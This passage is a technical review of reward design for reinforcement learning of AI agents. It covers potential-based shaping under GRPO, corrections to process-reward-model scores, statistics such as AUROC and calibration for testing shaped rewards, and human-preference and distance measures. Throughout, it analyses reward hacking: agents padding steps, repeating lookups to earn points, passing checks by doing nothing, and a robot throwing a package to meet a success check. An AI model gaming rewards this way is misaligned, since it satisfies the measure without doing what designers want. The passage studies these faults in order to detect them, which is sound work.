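GRPO stores no Q-values and instead compares attempts at the same task, which all start from the same prompt and so have the same Φ(s₀). When γ is 1, the final potentials are zero, and GRPO compares total returns, shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from every return in the group. Subtracting the group average cancels this shift, and the standard deviation doesn't change. The guarantee holds, but the update is exactly the one the success signal alone would have produced, so a group in which every attempt fails still provides no learning signal.

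Potential-based shaping helps only if designers credit steps separately, for example by crediting each action with the rewards that follow it. Shaping then subtracts the current state's potential from the sum of those rewards, which can reduce noise in the update without changing its average direction. Dividing by a group's standard deviation complicates this.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studied the problem on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks simulated in text. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next, and Φ was the accuracy of that prediction, between 0 and 1. The added reward was 0.1 times the change in Φ, and completing the task earned 10. Over an attempt, the changes sum to the final Φ minus the initial Φ, so the added reward could alter the return by at most 0.1.

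Even so, every run that combined this reward with GRPO's standard division by the standard deviation failed to learn the task or lost what it had learned. Wang counts eleven such collapses across two environments and three model sizes. On ALFWorld, the agents learned to predict their observations almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Final success rates were 0% or 1% whether the coefficient was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. When Wang removed only the division, success returned to the level of training without the prediction reward.

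The cause is the rescaling that makes small bonuses as powerful as large ones in a group of failures. Let λ be the coefficient and sᵢ the total change in Φ in attempt i. If the prediction reward is the main difference between the failed attempts, the advantage is approximately

λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ,

where s̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the totals, and λ has canceled out. Wang's code also normalized rewards across individual steps, up to about 200 at a time. The calculation therefore never used the telescoping total that was supposed to keep the reward harmless.

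These runs do not contradict the 1999 theorem. The theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, but Wang's potential scored the agent's own predictions, so it depended on the policy. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher. It shows that a small, telescoping total does not prevent failure under this kind of normalization, but not that a valid potential would fail in the same way.

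More generally, the theorem is about maximizing expected return, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that GRPO's average update generally differs from the gradient of that objective, because the division weights each prompt differently. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also attributes the change to the division rather than to subtracting the average. Designers who normalize step rewards this way therefore can't rely on the 1999 proof. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as an adaptive step size. This is reasonable when rewards are simply right or wrong, since the division then changes the size of each prompt's update and not its direction. The argument is weaker for a group of failures, where the step size depends entirely on the shaping terms.

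### Two corrections for learned step scores

Process reward models do not produce potential-based rewards, but designers can correct the models' scores afterward. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) adapts two earlier methods to combine step scores with a reward for a correct answer.

The first, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the attempt's average step score from each step's score. Scores of 1, 1, −1 and 1 average 0.5, so they become 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5. The corrected scores always add up to zero, so extra steps cannot raise the return. The bad step still has the lowest score, but if every step in an attempt scores 1, all the corrected scores are zero.

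The second, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes scores only where they would alter which attempts come out best. It lowers a failed attempt's scores if they would otherwise add up to at least as much as the best correct attempt earns, including the point for a correct answer. It raises a correct attempt's scores if that attempt would otherwise fall behind. Unlike GRM, it can leave failed attempts with different totals. However, it needs to know how many step points the best policy would collect, which is hard to estimate early in training, when successes are few.

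Forbes and colleagues tested both methods, as well as the differencing method of Gao and colleagues, on about 84,000 recorded attempts at 5,750 exam questions. The data came with a score of 1 or −1 for each line of reasoning. For each question, they checked which attempts had the highest total reward.

| Reward | Correct, top total | Correct, lower total | Wrong, top total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
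| Original step scores | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Differencing | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |

With the original scores, about 30% of the attempts with a top total had the wrong answer, which is a clear incentive for reward hacking. The 44.8% figure overstates the problem because it includes correct attempts that scored below other correct attempts with more good steps. Differencing lowers the share of top-scoring attempts that are wrong to about 21%. Wrong attempts with a top total rise from 3.2% to 13.5% of all attempts, but ties also become much more common, with 65% of all attempts sharing a top total.

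The zeros for GRM follow from its definition, because once the step scores add up to zero, an attempt's total is just its reward for the answer, and a wrong attempt can never beat a correct one. The data confirm this and show how often uncorrected scores would favor a wrong answer. Forbes and colleagues report no training run, so the study provides no evidence that either method helps a model learn faster or reach higher accuracy. If GRPO compared only total returns, GRM would have no effect, just like a correct potential.

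### Which tests a designer can skip

A designer who uses potential-based shaping correctly does not need to search for loops or padding that would make a worse policy optimal. Nor does the designer need to show that the potential correlates with success in order to protect the goal, since even a random potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The designer still needs to check the implementation, but the check is quick and exact. In every recorded episode, the discounted sum of the added rewards should equal −Φ(s₀). If it doesn't, the code probably omits γ somewhere or leaves a nonzero potential at the end of the episode.

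Correlation still matters for learning speed, because a potential helps most when it reflects how likely each state is to lead to success. The designer also needs a pilot run, a short training run on the candidate reward, because the theorem identifies the best policies but not the one a particular algorithm will reach before the training budget runs out. A misleading potential can use up much of that budget.

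The success check needs as much validation with potential-based shaping as without it. On the airline tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, doing nothing remains an optimal policy after shaping. If the retailer's database check passes an agent that promises the money too early, a good potential may just help the agent learn to pass that check sooner.

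## Measuring correlation on recorded attempts

Most shaped rewards lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping, so designers need evidence that high scores go with good results. The easiest source is attempts they have already recorded. They score each attempt with both the shaped reward and the true-goal measure, the best available measurement of what they want, and compare the scores. The records usually come from the base policy, the policy before any training on the new reward. Because this test requires no training, designers can try many candidate rewards on the same records.

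### Steps, attempts and policies

Designers can compare scores for single steps, whole attempts or whole policies, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Unit | Shaped reward | True-goal evidence | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Reward for one action | Change in the chance of success | Does the reward go to actions that help? |
| Attempt | Total over the attempt | Outcome of the attempt | Do higher-scoring attempts succeed more often? |
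| Policy | Average total over many attempts | Average outcome | Does the higher-scoring policy do better? |

To check the rewards for individual steps, designers need to know how much each action helped, which logs rarely record. With a simulator, they can estimate this by restarting the task many times from just before and just after the action and comparing the success rates. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 10 of 50 restarts from just before it looks up an order, and in 10 of 50 from just after. The shaped reward then gave points for a lookup that had no visible effect on the agent's chance of success.

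Failed attempts contain useful steps, so counting every step as bad mislabels some of them. In *ARS* (2026), a paper on rewards for robots, estimated progress rose in 23% to 27% of the intervals between video frames in attempts that the system predicted would fail. These rises need not be errors, since a robot can grasp an object correctly and drop it later. The paper also describes two progress models whose estimates did not change in 76.7% and 79.5% of the short segments they scored. Such estimates might rank whole attempts well but provide hardly any guidance on individual steps.

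Comparing policies comes closest to what designers want to know, because training replaces one policy with another. But it requires many attempts from each of several policies, and designers rarely have more than a handful of policies. Most tests therefore compare attempts, which can give the opposite result. Suppose a curt refund agent earns 3 points when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, and it succeeds 60% of the time. Another agent repeats its lookups, so it earns 6 points for a success and 4 for a failure, but it succeeds only 30% of the time. Within each agent's records, the points separate successes from failures perfectly. Yet the curt agent averages 2.2 points and the one that repeats lookups averages 4.6, so training the first to behave like the second would more than double the reward while halving the success rate.

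*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reversal in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 9,374 coding attempts. An agent's failed attempts tended to be longer than its successful ones, but the relationship often reversed when different agents were compared on the same task.

### A thousand refund attempts

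Suppose a partly trained refund agent has handled 1,000 real cases. The retailer counts a case as a success if the customer did not make contact again within 30 days and the cost was acceptable. It also sorts the cases by the points the agent earned on each.

| Points | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Middle | 380 | 114 | 30% |
| High | 120 | 84 | 70% |
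| All | 1,000 | 208 | 20.8% |

A common summary of such data is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counted as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Here there are 208 successes and 792 failures, which make 164,736 pairs. Treating all attempts within a group as tied, the calculation is:

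- Each of the 84 high-scoring successes beats 756 failures and ties with 36, which counts as 774. Together they contribute 65,016.
- Each of the 114 middle successes beats 490 failures and ties with 266, which counts as 623. Together they contribute 71,022.
- Each of the 10 low-scoring successes ties with 490 failures, which counts as 245. Together they contribute 2,450.

The sum is 138,488, and dividing by 164,736 gives an AUROC of about 0.84. Many designers would be happy with that.

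Now suppose the retailer reads the transcripts of the 20 highest-scoring attempts and finds that the agent looked up the same order again and again. Only two of the 20 succeeded, so the success rate in the top 2% of attempts is 10%, less than half the overall rate of 20.8%. The other 100 attempts in the high group succeeded 82% of the time. The 10% is a rough estimate because it comes from so few attempts (a 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%), and how many are enough depends on how rare the failures are. But the gap between 10% and 82% is far too large to be chance, and the repeated lookups explain it.

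If the retailer ranks those 20 attempts in a separate group at the very top, the AUROC falls only from 0.841 to 0.836, because they contain just 18 of the 792 failures. Training gives these attempts much more weight. In GRPO, for instance, an attempt that repeats its lookups would get the largest advantage in its group and become more likely. The AUROC averages over all pairs, so it is a poor guide to what happens at the top of the scale, where training pushes the agent.

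### What other statistics would reveal

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and ranges from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If the three refund groups earn 1, 2 and 3 points, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the Pearson correlation is 0.55 and the Spearman correlation is 0.53.

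If those 20 attempts with repeated lookups earn 20 points each instead of 3, the Pearson correlation drops to 0.11, while the Spearman correlation drops only to 0.52. A large gap between the two is a good reason to look at the highest scores. The gap won't always reveal the problem, though, because with 4 points each the Pearson correlation would still be 0.50.

Another drawback of Spearman correlation is that its maximum depends on the success rate when the outcome is simply success or failure. If a share p of attempts succeed and no scores are tied, the maximum is √(3p(1 − p)). A score that ranked every success above every failure would reach only 0.70 at the refund agent's success rate, and 0.17 if 1% of attempts succeeded. AUROC would be 1 in both cases, so it is easier to compare across agents. Kendall's tau-b, another rank statistic, is more useful for comparing two graded rankings.

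Rank statistics also don't measure the size of the differences between scores, which can change the policy that training favors. Suppose one policy always scores 0.5, and a second scores 0.9 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.45. Squaring every score keeps the attempts in the same order, so AUROC and Spearman correlation don't change. But the averages become 0.25 and 0.405, so training now favors the second policy.

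Calibration depends on the size of the scores. A score between 0 and 1 is calibrated if it matches the success rate of the attempts that receive it, so that 70% of the attempts scoring 0.7 succeed. To calculate the expected calibration error, designers sort attempts into bins by score, take the absolute difference between the average score and the success rate in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of attempts. A reward can be useful without being calibrated, since halving every score would ruin its calibration without changing which policy scores best. But if a score were calibrated for every policy, each policy's average score would equal its success rate, so the policy with the highest average score would also succeed most often. Recorded attempts can establish calibration only for the policies that produced them.

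Expected calibration error can also hide the repeated lookups. If the retailer rescales the points so that the low, middle and high groups average 0.02, 0.30 and 0.70, matching their success rates, the error is zero. If the 20 attempts with repeated lookups average 0.9 and get their own bin, the gap in that bin is 0.8, but the overall error rises only to about 0.03.

A predictor can get better at ranking attempts without its probabilities becoming more accurate. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues first predicted failures in 6,727 attempts from how often the same model had failed at the same task in its other attempts. When they added information from the current attempt, their AUROC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.894 to 0.923. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, stayed at 0.103.

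The high-progress failure rate is the share of attempts scoring above a chosen threshold that still fail. In the refund example, it is 30% for the high group (36 of 120) and 90% for the top 20. Because the rate depends so much on the threshold, designers should calculate it at several, including one high enough to isolate the highest scores.

This rate is easily confused with the share of failures that had a high score, which is only 4.5% for the retailer (36 of 792). Gan, He and colleagues (2026) report the second kind of figure in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They checked by hand 40 failed attempts in which web agents ran out of actions, and eight (20%) had completed at least 80% of the task at some point. Without a count of the successes that got as far, this figure doesn't show how often an attempt with 80% progress fails.

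### Mixing easy and hard tasks

A correlation can come entirely from differences between tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. If every attempt at the easy task gets a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard task gets 0.1, regardless of what the agent did, the AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. Within each task, all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.50.

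They split the pooled figure into two parts:

A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross,

where w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same task by the same model. A_within is the AUROC for those pairs and A_cross the AUROC for the rest. In the two-task example, 18 of the 100 pairs come from the same task, and the score ranks 81 of the other 82 correctly. The pooled figure is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.99, or 0.90.

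With thousands of tasks, w is close to zero. One of their collections contains 80,036 attempts at 3,591 programming tasks, and only 0.025% of its pairs match in task and model. On that collection, a score based only on how often each model fails at each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but exactly 0.500 within tasks. On τ²-bench, whose customer-service tasks are closer to the refund example, a score based on an agent's other attempts at the same task had a median pooled AUROC of 0.855.

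The same thing happens when language models answer questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested whether a model's certainty about its words predicts a correct answer. One measure of certainty had an AUROC of 0.799 when pooled across questions, but only 0.583 when comparing answers to the same question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also found sharp drops within questions across models and benchmarks. If the records contain only one attempt per problem, w is zero, as Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. Even a high pooled AUROC then measures only differences between problems.

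GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so the reward has to track success within each task. A reward that only separates easy tasks from hard ones gives every attempt in a group the same score, which provides no learning signal. The retailer should therefore compare attempts at the same refund request, or at least at requests of the same kind. If simple refunds earn more points and also go well more often, the 0.84 could come entirely from the mix of requests.

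Correcting for difficulty can introduce errors. A natural approach is to estimate a task's difficulty from the agent's success rate on its other attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts. For each success, 4 of the other 9 attempts succeeded, and for each failure, 5 of the other 9 did. The estimated success rate is therefore always higher for failures, and Bulut notes that its AUROC within the task is automatically 0. This result comes from leaving out the current attempt, so the right baseline for a score that ignores the attempt is still 0.5.

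A more serious limitation is that only tasks with both successes and failures provide pairs. In the main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, 22% to 28% of model-task combinations had mixed outcomes. For an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, ten attempts per task would give both outcomes in about 1% of tasks. Designers most need a shaped reward on tasks where every attempt fails, but those tasks provide no evidence about whether the reward tracks success. The retailer would have to collect many more attempts on those tasks or have people grade how close each failure came to success.

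Within a task, the early part of an attempt is often weak evidence of whether it will succeed. Using the collection of 80,036 attempts, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a model to predict failure from what the agent had done so far. Its AUROC within tasks was 0.517 after two turns and 0.653 after 20. Some of that rise could come from short attempts dropping out, but AUROC also rose in a fixed set of attempts that all lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The web agents that Gan and colleagues studied reported an average of 43 percentage points of progress from their first two actions. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the tasks are different, but designers should be suspicious of a reward that gives many points for the first few actions.

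Stronger agents may also be harder to judge. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC tended to be lower for more capable models, falling from 0.832 for the weakest to 0.490 and 0.444 for the two strongest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat this as an association, because the models differ in other ways. They studied predictors of failure rather than rewards, but their results are a reason to repeat the test as an agent improves.

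Even a good average within tasks can hide tasks where the score is useless. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) scored robot attempts by how consistent a model's predictions of the future were. The AUROC was above 0.9 on many tasks but close to 0.5 on some. One reason was that failures in which the robot barely moves are easy to predict, so they score as well as successes. These figures are also somewhat inflated, since the paper left out tasks on which failed attempts scored higher than successful ones.

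### A test of three rewards for web agents

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, applied several of these statistics to rewards for web agents. They generated 500 artificial websites for tasks such as shopping and banking, and trained a small model to use them. Their progress score Ψ is the weighted share of a task's conditions, such as having the right product in the cart, that the site's database and session records satisfy. At each step the agent earned 0.5 times the change in Ψ, minus small penalties for each step and for invalid updates. It also earned 1 point for completing the task.

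This reward looks like potential-based shaping, but the agent kept its progress points when an attempt ended, and the change in Ψ left out the discount factor of 0.99 used in training. The guarantee for potential-based shaping therefore doesn't apply, which was a good reason to test the reward.

They tested their score on attempts by partly trained versions of the agent, using tasks held back from training. They compared it with two alternatives, one that rewarded visible activity such as clicks and form edits, and one that used a language model to judge progress from the page. The five measures were calibration curves, AUROC, Spearman correlation, expected calibration error and the high-progress failure rate, which counts failures with progress above 0.8.

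Zhang and colleagues report that their score was more predictive and better calibrated than both alternatives, and had a much lower high-progress failure rate. For example, attempts with a progress score of 0.7 succeeded about 70% of the time. The activity score was high for many attempts in which the agent clicked and typed without meeting the task's requirements. The language model did better, but it overestimated progress when a page looked right but hidden database fields were wrong.

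However, some of the agreement arises because Zhang and colleagues build each task's progress score from the conditions in its success check. The alternatives had no such advantage. In *SkillGen* (2025), another paper on agents, the overlap is complete, because progress is the share of subgoals achieved and success means achieving all of them. Every success then has a final progress of 1 and every failure has less, so the AUROC would be exactly 1 even if the subgoals had nothing to do with what the user wanted. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a milder case in their own results, where two rankings of tasks had a Spearman correlation of 0.916, but both rankings used values divided by the same average cost.

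If Zhang and colleagues summed the total reward from their step rewards, it overlaps even more directly with success, because the step rewards include the point for success. Attempts lasted at most 40 steps, and each step subtracted 0.01. If progress starts at zero, a success without invalid updates has a total reward of at least 0.6, and a failure has less than 0.5. The totals would separate these successes from failures perfectly even if the progress score were meaningless. Designers should subtract any reward for success before calculating a correlation.

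The calibration result is also hard to reconcile with the method. Zhang and colleagues describe the conditions as necessary for success. If all of them had to hold at the end of a successful attempt, every success would have a progress score of 1, and attempts that ended at 0.7 would never succeed, rather than succeeding 70% of the time. Perhaps the agent can bypass some conditions, such as visiting a particular page, or perhaps some no longer hold by the end. The paper doesn't explain this, so it's unclear what a score of 0.7 means.

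The threshold of 0.8 can also exclude failures that the high-progress failure rate should catch. One example task, buying a wireless mouse for less than $30, has five conditions: the agent has visited the product, the price is within the limit, the product is in the cart, the checkout form is valid, and the order is placed. If the conditions have equal weights, an agent that does everything except place the order ends at exactly 0.8. The high-progress failure rate only counts attempts above 0.8, so it would leave out this failure.

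Mixing attempts from different tasks and versions of the agent may also have raised the correlations. Later versions probably make more progress and succeed more often, which would produce a correlation even if progress did not predict success among attempts by the same version. Zhang and colleagues give no separate results within tasks or within versions. Attempts from several versions cover more kinds of behavior than attempts from the base policy alone, but the researchers go too far in treating the low rate of high-progress failures as evidence that the reward is less vulnerable to hacking. The attempts include only behavior that partly trained agents had already found, and further training can weaken the correlation.

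They also did not compare the progress score or the success check with what a user wanted. They replayed 240 tasks by hand, but only to confirm that the tasks could be completed. Checks on web tasks can be wrong. Gan and colleagues reviewed the failed attempts of agents built on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, at 165 web tasks. In each of four settings, they found 9 to 14 attempts that had done what the user asked but failed the automatic check, often because of how the answer was formatted. Correcting these raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. So some failures with high progress may be successes that the check wrongly rejected. Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so they could not find attempts that had wrongly passed.

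The training results in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* are better evidence for the reward, because they include benchmarks with success checks that other researchers wrote. Agents trained with the progress reward succeeded on 43.8% of tasks in WebShop, a shopping benchmark, compared with 37.2% for agents trained on the success signal alone. On MiniWoB++, a set of short browser tasks, the figures were 55.4% and 48.5%. On a selection of tasks from WebArena, which uses more realistic websites, they were 18.6% and 14.7%. The WebArena difference could be noise, since each figure has a margin of nearly three points.

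## Comparing rewards by human rankings and by distance

The correlations in the last section require a measure of the true goal for every recorded attempt, but some goals have no formula or automatic check. For example, in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted a racing agent that wins with good sportsmanship, which usually takes human judges to evaluate. Designers can instead ask people which of two races they prefer and test the reward against those preferences.

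Judging whole attempts can also reveal faults that a success check misses. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid robot meant to walk up to a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes the reward code, produced a robot that threw the package instead. The package reached the target, so the attempt counted as a success. Lee and colleagues detected such faults by using a model that can interpret images to score the attempts against the instructions.

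### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues proposed a score for how well a reward matches a person's preferences, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of attempts, and the designer calculates which attempt in each pair has the higher return under the candidate reward. The coefficient measures their agreement with Kendall's tau-b:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

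P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The person doesn't have to compare every pair.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a driving example from Knox and MacGlashan. Driving safely has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and crashing has −50. Nearly everyone would rank them in this order, so the human and reward rankings agree on all three pairs and the coefficient is 1. If staying parked also had a return of −50, it would tie with crashing, and the coefficient would be 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

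A fourth policy drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The two rankings now agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient falls to (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Rank statistics ignore the size of differences, so single attempts would be ranked the same whether the penalty for a crash was 1 point or 1,000. Staying parked beats a drive with a 10% risk of crashing only if the return for a crash is below −90, and beats one with a 0.1% risk only if that return is below −9,990. Designers can therefore ask people about gambles to find weights that are wrong even though the order is right. The refund retailer could ask its managers whether they prefer an agent that solves 95% of cases and pays the wrong customer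 in the other 5%, or one that passes every case to a human. People find these questions harder than choosing between two videos, especially when the risks are small.

The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so 0.67 may overstate the agreement. If the car can't yet drive safely every time, the one pair on which the rankings disagree determines whether training favors risky driving or staying parked.

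*How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives* (Knox and MacGlashan, 2024) had already described ways to detect misaligned rewards from human preferences. According to Muslimani and colleagues, those checks determine only whether a reward is misaligned, not by how much. That is enough to reject a reward, since one clear disagreement, like the one about the parked car, is a good reason to change it. The coefficient is more useful when every candidate has some flaw and the designer must choose among them.

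Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, provided that the two items in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient in tasks that never end. (In tasks that do end, the final potential also has to be zero.)

The condition is needed because shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return. Suppose one refund attempt has a return of 1.0 and starts from a request with a potential of 0.6, while another has a return of 0.7 and starts from a request with a potential of 0.1. After shaping, the returns are 0.4 and 0.6, so their order reverses even though the shaping is harmless. The retailer should therefore ask people to compare attempts at the same request.

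### Two studies with eleven people each

Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to test whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

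Participants chose between two rewards four times in each of three conditions. They saw the rewards alone, the rewards with their coefficients, or the rewards with their coefficients and a plot of the rankings. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward did better than agents trained on the other. The success rate was 65% with the rewards alone, 93% with the coefficients and 95% with the plot as well. The 41% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is relative; the rate rose by about 28 percentage points when participants saw the coefficients. Nine of the 11 participants (82%) found the information most useful in a condition that included the coefficients.

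The main weakness is that the ranking behind the coefficient came from the same measure used to judge the participants' choices, not from a person. The researchers told participants that a domain expert had ranked 12 attempts, but they had actually ranked them by the number of steps without hunger. So the study shows that practitioners choose better when they have a summary of the right answer, but it doesn't test whether real human rankings would be accurate enough to help.

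The differences between the rewards were also large. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger per 200-step episode, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better reward. Every participant tried all three conditions, so it is fairly credible that the coefficient helped them make these choices. The size of the benefit is uncertain with so few people, and the result may not apply to choosing between two good rewards.

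*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used real human judgments and a harder task. One author compared 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent has to land a vehicle on a pad between two flags. Eleven other practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward. Six practitioners used the coefficient and five did not. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs for the group that used the coefficient and 20% for the other group.

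This difference is less certain than it looks. The standard error for the group without the coefficient is 0.20, the largest possible for five rates that average 0.20, so one participant's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. If one more person in that group had found a working reward, the group's rate would have been about 40%. The size of the effect is also surprising, because both groups saw the returns for each pair of clips, and the coefficient only summarized how often those returns matched the expert's preferences.

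### Mistaken judgments and missing attempts

People often disagree about which attempt is better. Ma and colleagues asked ten judges who knew Gran Turismo to compare pairs of races, and the judges agreed 78.5% of the time. A reward that matched a judge's choices that often would have a coefficient of 2 × 0.785 − 1, or 0.57, assuming no ties. If all the judges made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be right about 88% of the time, and even a perfect reward would score about 0.76. Designers should therefore measure how often their judges agree before deciding that a coefficient is too low.

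Designers can manage random mistakes by collecting more comparisons. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) support this with a proof about a smoothed version of the coefficient, which they use to train reward models. In the limit of no smoothing, noisy judgments lead to the same best reward as perfect ones, as long as the judgment on each pair is right more often than not.

Systematic mistakes break that condition. If the retailer's reviewers read only the transcripts, they might consistently prefer an agent that promises the money too early, because they can't see the customer getting in touch again. More comparisons by the same reviewers would only make the retailer more confident in the wrong reward. The retailer would do better to show reviewers what happened afterward, or to use the record of repeat contacts for these cases.

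It is also unclear how many attempts people need to rank. In Hungry-Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues calculated the coefficients of 54 rewards from small samples of attempts and compared them with those from 1,200 attempts. The average correlation was 0.83 for samples of 12 and 0.93 for samples of 25.

Ma and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they tested whether the coefficient could predict which of two rewards would produce the better agent, as judged by a model's preferences between the trained agents. The predictions were clearly better than chance only with about 100 comparisons or more. Their system collected ten comparisons per round for at most four rounds, so they concluded that filtering rewards by the coefficient had probably contributed little to their results.

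A full ranking of 12 attempts contains 66 comparisons, so the numbers are closer than they seem. But the tests measure different things. The Hungry-Thirsty test shows only that a small sample gives similar results to a large one, and a large sample can still omit an important kind of behavior. For example, if none of the retailer's ranked attempts contains repeated lookups, the reward could rank every pair correctly and still give its highest return to an agent that looks up the same order twenty times.

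Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking different kinds of attempts, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. Designers can also add handwritten exploits to the sample, much as Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with nonsense steps. The sample will still lack any exploit that the agents haven't found and the designers haven't thought of.

### Rewards overfitted by trial and error

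Most practitioners design rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and start again. Booth and colleagues (2023) examined this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. According to Muslimani and colleagues' summary of the work, practitioners struggled to set even the four weights in Hungry-Thirsty, and trial and error can lead to overfitting. A designer may adjust a reward until it works with one algorithm or one version of the task, without noticing that it fails with others.

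Muslimani and colleagues' training results show how easily this could happen. They trained agents on each reward with three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings for each algorithm, and ten random seeds. Agents trained on one of the better rewards averaged 37 steps without hunger, with a standard deviation of 44. The best policy averages about 96 steps, so with a standard deviation that large, most agents must have been close to either zero or the best possible result. A designer who tried only one algorithm with one combination of settings could have concluded that this reward was excellent or that it was useless.

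The coefficient avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on training an agent, but designers can still overfit a reward to the ranked attempts. In the Lunar Lander study, participants who had the coefficient adjusted their weights 44 times on average and checked each version against the same expert's preferences. With eight weights and that many tries, some of the improvement may reflect peculiarities of the ranked attempts. Designers should set aside some of the comparisons and use them only once, to test the final reward.

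### Distances between reward functions

Designers who already have a reward they trust can compare a candidate with it directly, without asking people or training an agent. Potential-based shaping and multiplying a reward by a positive number don't change which policies are best, but they do change the result of subtracting one reward from the other. A useful distance therefore has to remove their effects first.

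Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward R into a standard form. For a transition from state s to state s′ through action a, this is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average E is over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for leaving s, it also lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. Subtracting that average therefore cancels the shaping. The term for s′ works in the same way, and the last term removes constants. EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

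A small EPIC distance limits the regret, which here means the return that an agent loses, according to the trusted reward, by following the best policy for the candidate. The regret is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ),

where D is the distance and ‖R‖ measures the size of the trusted reward. K is at least 1 and grows when the sample underrepresents transitions that the best policies make. The bound is loose. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every reward is 1 or −1. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so an agent can't lose more than 200. The bound is at least 1,600D, so it tells the designer nothing unless the distance is below 0.125.

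EPIC combines states at random, so some of its transitions are impossible. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out that this is a problem for reward models, which learn from data. A model trained on a home robot's behavior has no data on the robot teleporting across a room, so its score for that transition is likely to be arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), also removes the effects of shaping and scale, but it uses a model of the environment to choose transitions that are possible or nearly so. For learned rewards in two simulated settings, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did, but they did not prove a limit on regret.

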